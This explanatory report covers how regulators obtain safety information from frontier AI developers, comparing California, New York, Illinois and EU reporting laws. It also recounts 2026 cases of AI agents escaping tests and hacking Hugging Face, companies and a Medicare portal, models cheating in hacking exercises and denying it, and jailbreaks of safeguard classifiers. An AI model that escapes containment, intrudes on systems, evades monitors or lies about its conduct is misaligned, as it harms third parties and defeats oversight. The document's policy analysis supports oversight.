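# How regulators obtain safety-critical information from AI developers and security agencies

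## What do regulators need to know, and who knows it?

An information asymmetry exists when one party knows much more than the other about what they are dealing in. In regulation, the term means that a company knows far more than its regulator about the activity the regulator oversees. This is true to some degree in every regulated industry, because the people who run a factory know it best. Much regulatory law consists of ways to narrow the gap, such as reporting duties, inspections, audits, and protection for employees who speak up. Disclosure-based institutions are bodies and rules that work mainly through such means, and only secondarily through licences or bans.

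Advanced AI is a hard case for regulators. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. EU law calls these companies providers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on which more than 30 countries and international organisations advised, describes what developers know and outsiders mostly do not: which data went into training, which safety problems came up, and how the models did in internal tests. Outside scientists cannot check this information by building a comparable model, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public.

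Bengio and colleagues distinguish this from gaps in the science itself. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and they often cannot explain why it produced a given output. A reporting duty can only give a government facts that the company already has. Together, the two problems produce what the same report calls an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those that wait for firm evidence may leave the public exposed.

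In the worst case, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew that it existed. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives this possibility as a reason for mandatory reports of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles. More commonly, regulators who do not know what developers are doing write rules for the wrong things, or learn about a problem after it has done damage.

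Regulators in other dangerous industries get information earlier than AI regulators do. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites nuclear plants, where US inspectors work on site with real-time monitoring data, and medicines, where companies submit trial protocols and results before a drug reaches the market. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) explains that AI differs because governments are still deciding whether and how to regulate it, and they need information to make that decision. Tax and drug authorities can demand confidential records because lawmakers have already decided what firms must do, and therefore what the state may see.

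Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information secret, since secrecy protects intellectual property and can protect the model from attackers. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and add that secrecy can also hide bad practice, such as training on unlicensed data. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer is withholding information for good reasons or to hide bad practice.

### The early case for reporting, and the bodies that now receive reports

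Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) made an early and fairly complete case for reporting in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind or did the work there. They started from a gap in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that at the time held more than 2,000 reports, but only of tangible harms from AI systems already in use. It left out near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Safety regulators can often learn from these before anyone is hurt. The paper proposed that developers tell governments about current and upcoming training runs, risk assessments, incidents, near misses and safeguards. Other developers would receive the information on risks and safeguards, provided they contributed reports of their own.

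They also said that to use such reports, a government body needs enough security to keep the information from leaking, the technical competence to understand it, the legal authority and resources to act on it, and independence. They doubted that one agency would be the right recipient for everything, and these qualities are now in fact spread across several bodies.

The European Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the legal authority to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs the confidential portal through which developers report critical safety incidents, which state law requires them to disclose.

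The US federal government relies on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. Its NIST web page uses a newer name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. An executive order of late September 2026 told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as TechRadar reported in *'Yes, we will make that change'*. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, is the body best equipped to keep a secret, which also makes it the hardest for others to learn from. The UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the British science ministry, has some of the strongest technical staff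 of any government but no power to compel a company to do anything.

### Six kinds of information and who holds them

Governments first need to know what a model can do. Outsiders can find out a good deal of this for themselves if the developer helps. The British AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, describes how OpenAI's models performed on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A setup error had placed the models further inside the network than the testers intended, and the models faced no human defenders. Even so, the institute called its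 findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times's *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

The institute ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, which the public cannot do. So the developer is the first to know what a model can do, and outside evaluators are second. How much the evaluators learn depends on which version of the model they get. After release, anyone can experiment with the public version.

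The effectiveness of safeguards varies widely between models. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that Gray Swan, an AI security company, measured how often malicious instructions hidden in a prompt changed a model's behaviour. The rate was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for one of Nvidia's Nemotron models. An evaluator can run this kind of test on a product already in use.

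Some developers have let outsiders test safeguards that the public never sees. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISI and the UK institute access to non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. The government testers found several ways round them, including universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that work across many kinds of request. In another case, a staff member of METR, an independent evaluation group, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and discovered new vulnerabilities. Both tests gave the developers a chance to fix the weaknesses, which is a reasonable argument that access benefits the companies too.

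Regulators also need to know what went wrong in training or testing. The developer has the logs, but an accident that spreads beyond the company leaves evidence elsewhere. In 2026, agents running on OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The victim of such an intrusion can examine its own systems without the developer's permission. The developer does not always know more than outsiders do. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, as saying that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. Investigators also cannot rely on asking the model. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models broke the rules in a series of hacking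 exercises set by the UK institute, and that most denied it when questioned.

The information gap between developers and regulators is widest for internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not it ever releases the model. Internal use generates none of the user complaints, press coverage or academic studies that a product on the market does, and Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot independently work out which internal systems exist, what they are capable of or what tasks they perform. Internal use is also riskier than it sounds, because employees often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and developers may let a model edit company code or launch training runs.

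Outsiders know about this mostly from what companies choose to disclose. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that its staff used the Mythos Preview model widely in the later stages of that model's own development. Charnock and colleagues list questions that such disclosures leave unanswered: how long the models work without a human steering them, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to make the models fool their monitors. Only the developer and its employees can answer these questions. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that full publication could reveal proprietary methods to rivals and help attackers, or a misaligned model, evade the monitoring. They propose that developers publish summaries and give the details to regulators and trusted third parties.

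Regulators face a similar difficulty with the security of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without the developer's safeguards around it. When OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the highest cyber-risk level in its safety policy, it said it had introduced stricter isolation and encrypted the model's checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports this on the company's word. California requires developers to describe such measures publicly, as the law firm Fisher Phillips notes, but a description detailed enough for readers to judge them would also help a thief. A cloud company that hosts the weights also knows something about how they are protected, and an intelligence agency that watches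 foreign hackers may know of an attempted theft that the developer has missed.

Computing power is the easiest of these things to measure and the least informative. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that governments use it as a stand-in for capability and risk because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. When a developer rents its machines, the cloud company also has a record of their use, so a regulator has, in principle, someone else to ask. In practice, Bengio and colleagues find that information moves only in fragments between developers, the businesses that deploy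 their models and the companies that supply the infrastructure. They also warn that training compute is becoming a less useful signal, because developers can now improve results by using more computing power when the model is answering.

### The channels to a regulator

Information of any of these kinds can reach a regulator in six ways, and each has its own weak point.

| Channel | What it depends on |
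|---|---|
| Publication | The developer's candour about its own products |
| Mandatory report | The company noticing an event and judging that the law covers it |
| Answer to a formal request | The regulator knowing whom to ask, and for what |
| Inspection or test | Access to the right version of the model, and staff able to test it |
| Insider | An employee who recognises a problem and will risk a career over it |
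| Sharing between agencies | The first agency having the information and being free to pass it on |

Developers first shared safety information by publishing it, and they still share much of it that way. In August 2026 OpenAI voluntarily announced a potential shift in its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, citing openness towards the public and the security community. But Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page justifies mandatory reporting on the ground that not all developers had reported consistently or sufficiently when reporting was voluntary. California's portal now accepts incident reports and periodic summaries of the risks that developers see in their own internal use.

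A formal request for information obliges a company to answer questions or hand over documents. The AI Office sent its first requests in late August 2026, within weeks of gaining the power to do so. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the requests covered how providers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, whether external experts evaluate the models, and how providers monitor them once they are on the market.

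Testing gives a government better evidence than the company's own account, but in the United States it requires the company's consent. NIST announced in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* names Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as the latest developers to sign agreements.

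Agencies can also pool their information. The NSA and CAISI both take part in TRAINS, a federal taskforce that tests AI for national security risks. According to NIST, it drew on more than 10 agencies in May 2026. California may pass the reports it receives to the federal government. It is less certain that federal agencies will share information with California, because much of what a security agency learns is classified.

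These channels depend on one another more than the table suggests. For internal systems, Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator cannot demand documents until it establishes that the law covers a system, but the facts it needs to establish this are in the documents. The regulator therefore needs information from another source, such as an incident report, an employee's tip or a newspaper story. In early November 2026, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about escaped agents, and Virkkunen told ECO and other reporters that the Commission had learned of some of the cases from the press.

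## What must AI developers report by law?

Legal duties to report safety information about frontier models are new. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027. The three state laws share most of their wording. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year.

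### California's SB 53

SB 53 classifies developers by revenue and by how much computation they use to train models. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has begun a training run intended to exceed that amount. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, according to the statute's text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation.

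Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which here means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human supervision; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity.

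A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and manages these risks. The framework has to cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the company treats a capability as dangerous, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model in internal use will evade the company's oversight. The company decides what to write on each topic, but it must follow the framework once it is published. A breach can bring a fine, as Kodama and Chen (2026) point out in *Frontier AI safety regulations*. Because the state enforces commitments that the company wrote itself, the company can make them harder to breach by keeping them vague. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

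Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need only give the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full version for five years.

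A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which the statute defines as making the model available to a third party, so a model used only inside the company does not need one. For internal use, California instead requires large developers to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from that use. They submit these summaries through a confidential portal every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Cal OES does not get the underlying test data, as Kwon and Casper note, and the statute does not list questions that the summary must answer.

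#### What counts as a critical safety incident

Developers of any size must report critical safety incidents. The statute recognises four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
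- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

SB 53 requires developers to report an incident that has harmed no one only if they conclude that a model acted deceptively and that the incident raised the risk of a catastrophe. The theft of a leading model's weights does not have to be reported unless someone is injured as a result. The law's whistleblower protections use a wider definition, which also covers stolen weights that lead to property damage, but that definition does not determine what companies must report. Kolt and colleagues had wanted governments to hear about near misses, but the law does not require developers to report most of them.

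A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. On the reporting form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use. A developer may amend its report if it learns more, but it does not have to. Members of the public can also report incidents, and Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page directs them to the same portal as developers.

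Few people will read the reports and summaries that developers submit. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and Cal OES must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Cal OES or the state attorney general may forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The statute has no such provision for the summaries. The public will get an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. The state's schedule, Cal OES's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first one as due on 1 January 2027. Because there are so few frontier developers, Cal OES may find it hard to publish anything specific without revealing which company it is about.

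The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Only the attorney general can sue for it. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have the same duty to report incidents, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

Cal OES may accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting standard in place of its own. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a secrecy clause in a defence contract could in principle prevent the state from learning of an incident.

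### What New York and Illinois change

New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a replacement on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The replacement repealed the earlier text and set a start date of 1 January 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adopts California's thresholds and four kinds of incident almost word for word.

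New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, much less than California's 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. SB 53 does not define that word, so a company in the middle of an internal inquiry could argue that it has not discovered anything yet. That argument is harder to make under New York's wording. Both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

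New York also gives the work to a different sort of regulator, a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Large developers pay its running costs. The office can add reporting requirements by regulation, without new legislation, for example on what companies must hand over after an incident. It may share both incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies. If it accepts a federal reporting standard as equivalent, companies must still send it copies of their federal filings. Frameworks must describe the company's methods "in detail", a phrase missing from California's law. A first violation can cost a large developer $1 million and each later one $3 million.

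Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The act keeps the same incident definition, the 72-hour limit and New York's scale of penalties. Developers must send each incident report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, which makes it less likely that a report will go unread. Large developers must provide the risk summaries in their transparency reports in machine-readable form. The duty to publish a framework starts only in 2028, as does a yearly independent audit that neither of the other states requires.

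New York and Illinois will require companies to report incidents sooner than California does, but they cover the same rare events. None of the three laws covers the theft of a model's weights if the theft injures nobody.

### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act is binding law. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary and details how a provider can meet the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explain how the Commission interprets key terms. They are not binding, but the Commission will follow them when it enforces the Act. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

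Under the Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it covers more models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, but can argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The duty applies to each model, not just to the company as under the state laws, and it applies regardless of the provider's revenue.

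All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, give this documentation to the AI Office on request, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models have some exemptions. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, secure the models against attack and report serious incidents. Companies that have signed the Code also send the AI Office a safety and security framework and a report on each model. Charnock and colleagues note that the model report must describe how the company has used the model, including in developing and evaluating other models. California does not explicitly require this in its quarterly summaries.

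The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. This is far broader than California's definition, since one person's serious illness is enough and discrimination that breaks EU law can qualify without physical harm. But the Act, too, is about harm that has already happened, and it has no equivalent of California's provision on models that deceive their developers.

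The Act requires a report "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days for general-purpose models. The Code sets the deadlines, which Kodama and Chen list as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Theft of model weights falls under the five-day rule even if nobody is hurt. This requirement is the clearest difference between the European and American regimes, though it may depend on the Code, because the Act's own definition does not mention cybersecurity breaches. A provider that has not signed the Code could therefore argue that stolen weights alone are not reportable.

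The Code also requires signatories to keep reporting after the first notice. While an incident remains unresolved, a signatory must send an update at least every four weeks, and it must send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must trace the chain of events, analyse the root cause and set out corrective measures. A regulator could apply lessons from such a report to other companies, but it may learn little more from California's short, plain statement than that an incident happened.

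Signatories to the Code's safety chapter include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Meta declined to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission by other means that it does. According to the Commission's guidelines, as quoted by Kodama and Chen, non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models, since the AI Office will know less about what they do. This gives companies an incentive to sign, but making these extra requests takes AI Office staff time.

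South Korea and China require less of this kind of reporting, or require it for other purposes. Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, companies whose systems took at least 10²⁶ operations to train must manage risks over the system's life and submit the results to the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised to wait at least a year before collecting any fines. In China, companies that offer generative AI services to the public must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration if those services could sway public opinion. The 2023 rules on generative AI do not cover models that a company does not offer to the public. Separate cybersecurity rules require network operators to report serious incidents within hours, whether or not AI is involved.

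### The four laws side by side

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports incidents** | Frontier developers (over 10²⁶ operations) | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Frontier developers (over 10²⁶ operations) | Providers of models with systemic risk (presumed over 10²⁵ operations) |
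| **What goes to the government** | Critical safety incidents; summaries of internal-use risk | The same, plus a disclosure statement | The same as New York, plus a redacted audit report from 2028 | Notice of each model; serious incidents; under the Code, frameworks and model reports |
| **To whom** | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; incidents also to the attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
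| **How fast after an incident** | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| **Who may read the reports** | Cal OES; it or the attorney general may forward incident reports within government | The office, which may forward incident reports and internal-use summaries within government | The agency and attorney general, who may forward incident reports within government | AI Office and national authorities, under a duty of confidentiality |
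| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat, large developers only | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Must developers identify themselves?** | No | Yes, every two years | Yes, every year | Yes, for each model above the threshold |

### Internal models and the problem of jurisdiction

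A regulator can enforce these duties only against a company that the law covers, and for internal models the facts that determine coverage are mostly in the company's own records. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are clearly frontier developers, because they sell the models and publish frameworks for them. Coverage is harder to establish for a company that trains a very large model and never releases it. SB 53 covers such a company from the day training begins, but to show that it owed California a report, the state would need to know how many operations the training run used or was meant to use. If the company has published nothing and no employee has come forward, Cal OES may not know to ask. Kwon and Casper describe this circular problem.

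The problem persists, in a milder form, for well-known companies. The state laws require frameworks to explain how a developer reviews risks before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but as Kwon and Casper observe, none of them defines the word. The laws also don't define which changes to a model are large enough to need a new disclosure, so each developer has to decide in its own framework. This matters more for internal systems than for products, because staff can retrain an internal model or connect it to new tools week by week, with no release date to prompt a new risk review. New York's act also covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. If engineers in California use an internal model on servers in Texas, New York has no obvious way of finding out whether anyone in the state uses it too.

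The computing threshold leaves a further gap, because the law does not cover models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, however capable they are. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents involving such models, but do not require it. When an internal model is built on an earlier frontier model, the operations used to train the earlier model count towards its total, so fine-tuning does not take it outside the law.

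EU law is also ambiguous about whether it covers internal systems. Kwon and Casper read the AI Act as covering at least some of them, because it applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use and exempts only those built and used solely for scientific research. Yet the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. An internal model that writes a developer's code and runs its experiments does both research and the company's daily work, so a provider and the AI Office could each cite a passage in their favour. Signatories owe a full model report when they put a model on the market. Before that, the AI Office relies mainly on the company's general framework, although the duty to report serious incidents applies throughout a model's life.

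In New York and Illinois, a large developer must register by filing a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contact people. New York's office will publish a list of the companies that have filed and can charge a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file, according to the closing sections of the bill on the New York State Senate's site. Illinois has the same arrangement. Not filing for a full year would cost $365,000 on top of any other penalty, which is little to a company with revenues of half a billion dollars. A regulator with a list can at least ask why a company is missing from it. But as Kwon and Casper point out about New York, registration identifies developers, not their internal systems. The list will not show how many models a company runs in-house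 or what they do.

California has no register of the developers its law covers. However, its legislature has required the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer, and to consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. Computing power is a poor measure by that standard because outsiders can usually only estimate it. Revenue is easier to check for listed companies than for private ones.

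#### What researchers want developers to disclose

Charnock and colleagues argue that reporting should depend on how a company uses a model internally. They count a model as internally deployed if staff use it for privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can buy the same model. Most earlier work, including Kwon and Casper's, counted only systems available only inside the company. Under that narrower definition, a developer could omit its most heavily used research assistant from a report because the public can use it too.

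Their full list of questions is long, so they name four that they think would tell regulators a lot at little cost to developers:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of the public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

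Under existing laws, a developer could include the answers in its quarterly summary to California, and New York's office could use its rulemaking power to require them. Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly. They also discuss Delaney and colleagues' suggestion that a developer update its report whenever a change undermines its safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose. The length of the update would depend on how much the risk had grown, so a quarter with little added risk would need only a short confirmation. Regulators can enforce fixed dates more easily because they can see when a report is late. A report triggered by a change in risk arrives when it is most useful, but only if the developer notices the change and admits that it matters.

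Asking developers more detailed questions would not make their answers reliable. Charnock and colleagues accept that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if nobody outside can check, but they think the temptation is weak because published frameworks leave a written record that regulators can later hold against the company. The state laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. This prohibition does more to deter developers from lying about risks than from failing to look for them. Charnock and colleagues cite a warning from METR that pressure to publish may discourage companies from examining their own practices too closely. A duty to summarise "any assessment" could have the same effect, because a developer that does fewer assessments has less to report.

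## What did the reporting rules reveal when AI agents escaped from tests in 2026?

Reporting rules played little part in revealing the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. An agent is a model set up to take actions by itself, such as running commands or visiting websites. In July, when California's reporting law was six months old, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Over the next two months, Anthropic and Google confirmed that their models had also entered other companies' systems during tests, and Australia learned that an OpenAI agent had breached a government website.

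### How the Hugging Face breach came to light

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released to the public during the episode, and a research model it never meant to release. The agents exploited a flaw in a software service inside the test environment to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers.

OpenAI's technical report dates the start of these events to 8 July. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), begins early on 9 July and covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says it had also reported the attack to law enforcement.

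OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its research network. OpenAI staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those credentials. OpenAI announced its models' role on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

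OpenAI's staff had seen earlier signs. Around 26 May, an internal team observed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same kind of test, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the software service. The responders took the service offline, and the hacking tests resumed two days later. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. None of them involved an injury, so the laws then in force gave the company no clear duty to report them.

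European Commission officials said on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before going public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). OpenAI had made the connection only on 20 July, so the Commission can have had at most about a day's notice from OpenAI.

### What other companies found, and whom they told

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents, all in tests run with Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for several developers. As Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains, a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected to the internet. BTW Media reports that one model reached a company's credentials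 and production data, and that another scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into an application.

Anthropic stopped the affected tests on 23 July, told the three organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. Its search missed a fourth incident from January, which a later scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have started until seven months after this one happened.

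Google's case also involved Irregular. In May, a Gemini model was supposed to attack a fictional company, which happened to share its name with a real one. The model guessed passwords to get into one real company's systems and used login details from public repositories to get into two others. Google told the Wall Street Journal that the model had stopped each time it identified the systems as real, according to *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (Anews, 2026).

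Irregular told Google about the breaches in late July. Google informed the three businesses and the federal authorities, as Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports, but it told the public only on 18 September, after the Journal had asked. Google argued that the breaches had caused no harm and compared them to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find weaknesses in its systems. The comparison is poor because a company that runs a bug bounty has invited the outsiders to look.

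Irregular may have known more about these failures than any single developer. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, according to Irregular's spokesperson, the same security issues were behind incidents at several labs, and the company had notified all of them in late July. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed breaches in tests that Irregular ran. The state laws put the duty to report on developers, so Irregular had no duty to tell a regulator about the shared security issues.

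#### The Medicare portal

Australia's case shows that news can travel slowly even after a company decides to share it. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when it hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

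Documents released in the Australian parliament allowed Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) to reconstruct what followed:

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally, after a review covering billions of test and training runs.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
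- On 11 September, almost 36 hours later, the agency's staff came across the email in a daily check of the inbox.
- On 15 September, they confirmed that the weakness was real.
- The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email.

OpenAI emailed the agency 84 days after the breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The company attributed the four weeks between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government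 health portal* (2026).

#### OpenAI's list and the "tens of thousands"

OpenAI adopted a public policy on disclosure after outsiders exposed another case. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published evidence that AI agents had made roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

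Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the framework appeared on 16 September with six new cases. The Medicare breach was not among them, although OpenAI had known about it for a month. Tom's Hardware explains that cases affecting a third party go on what OpenAI calls its "Slow Track". There is a security reason for the delay, since an early announcement could draw attackers to a weakness that the victim has not yet fixed. The delay also means that the public may hear first about incidents confined to the company.

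The published cases are a small part of what the companies are investigating. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Her sources said the total included both failed and successful attempts, and that most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

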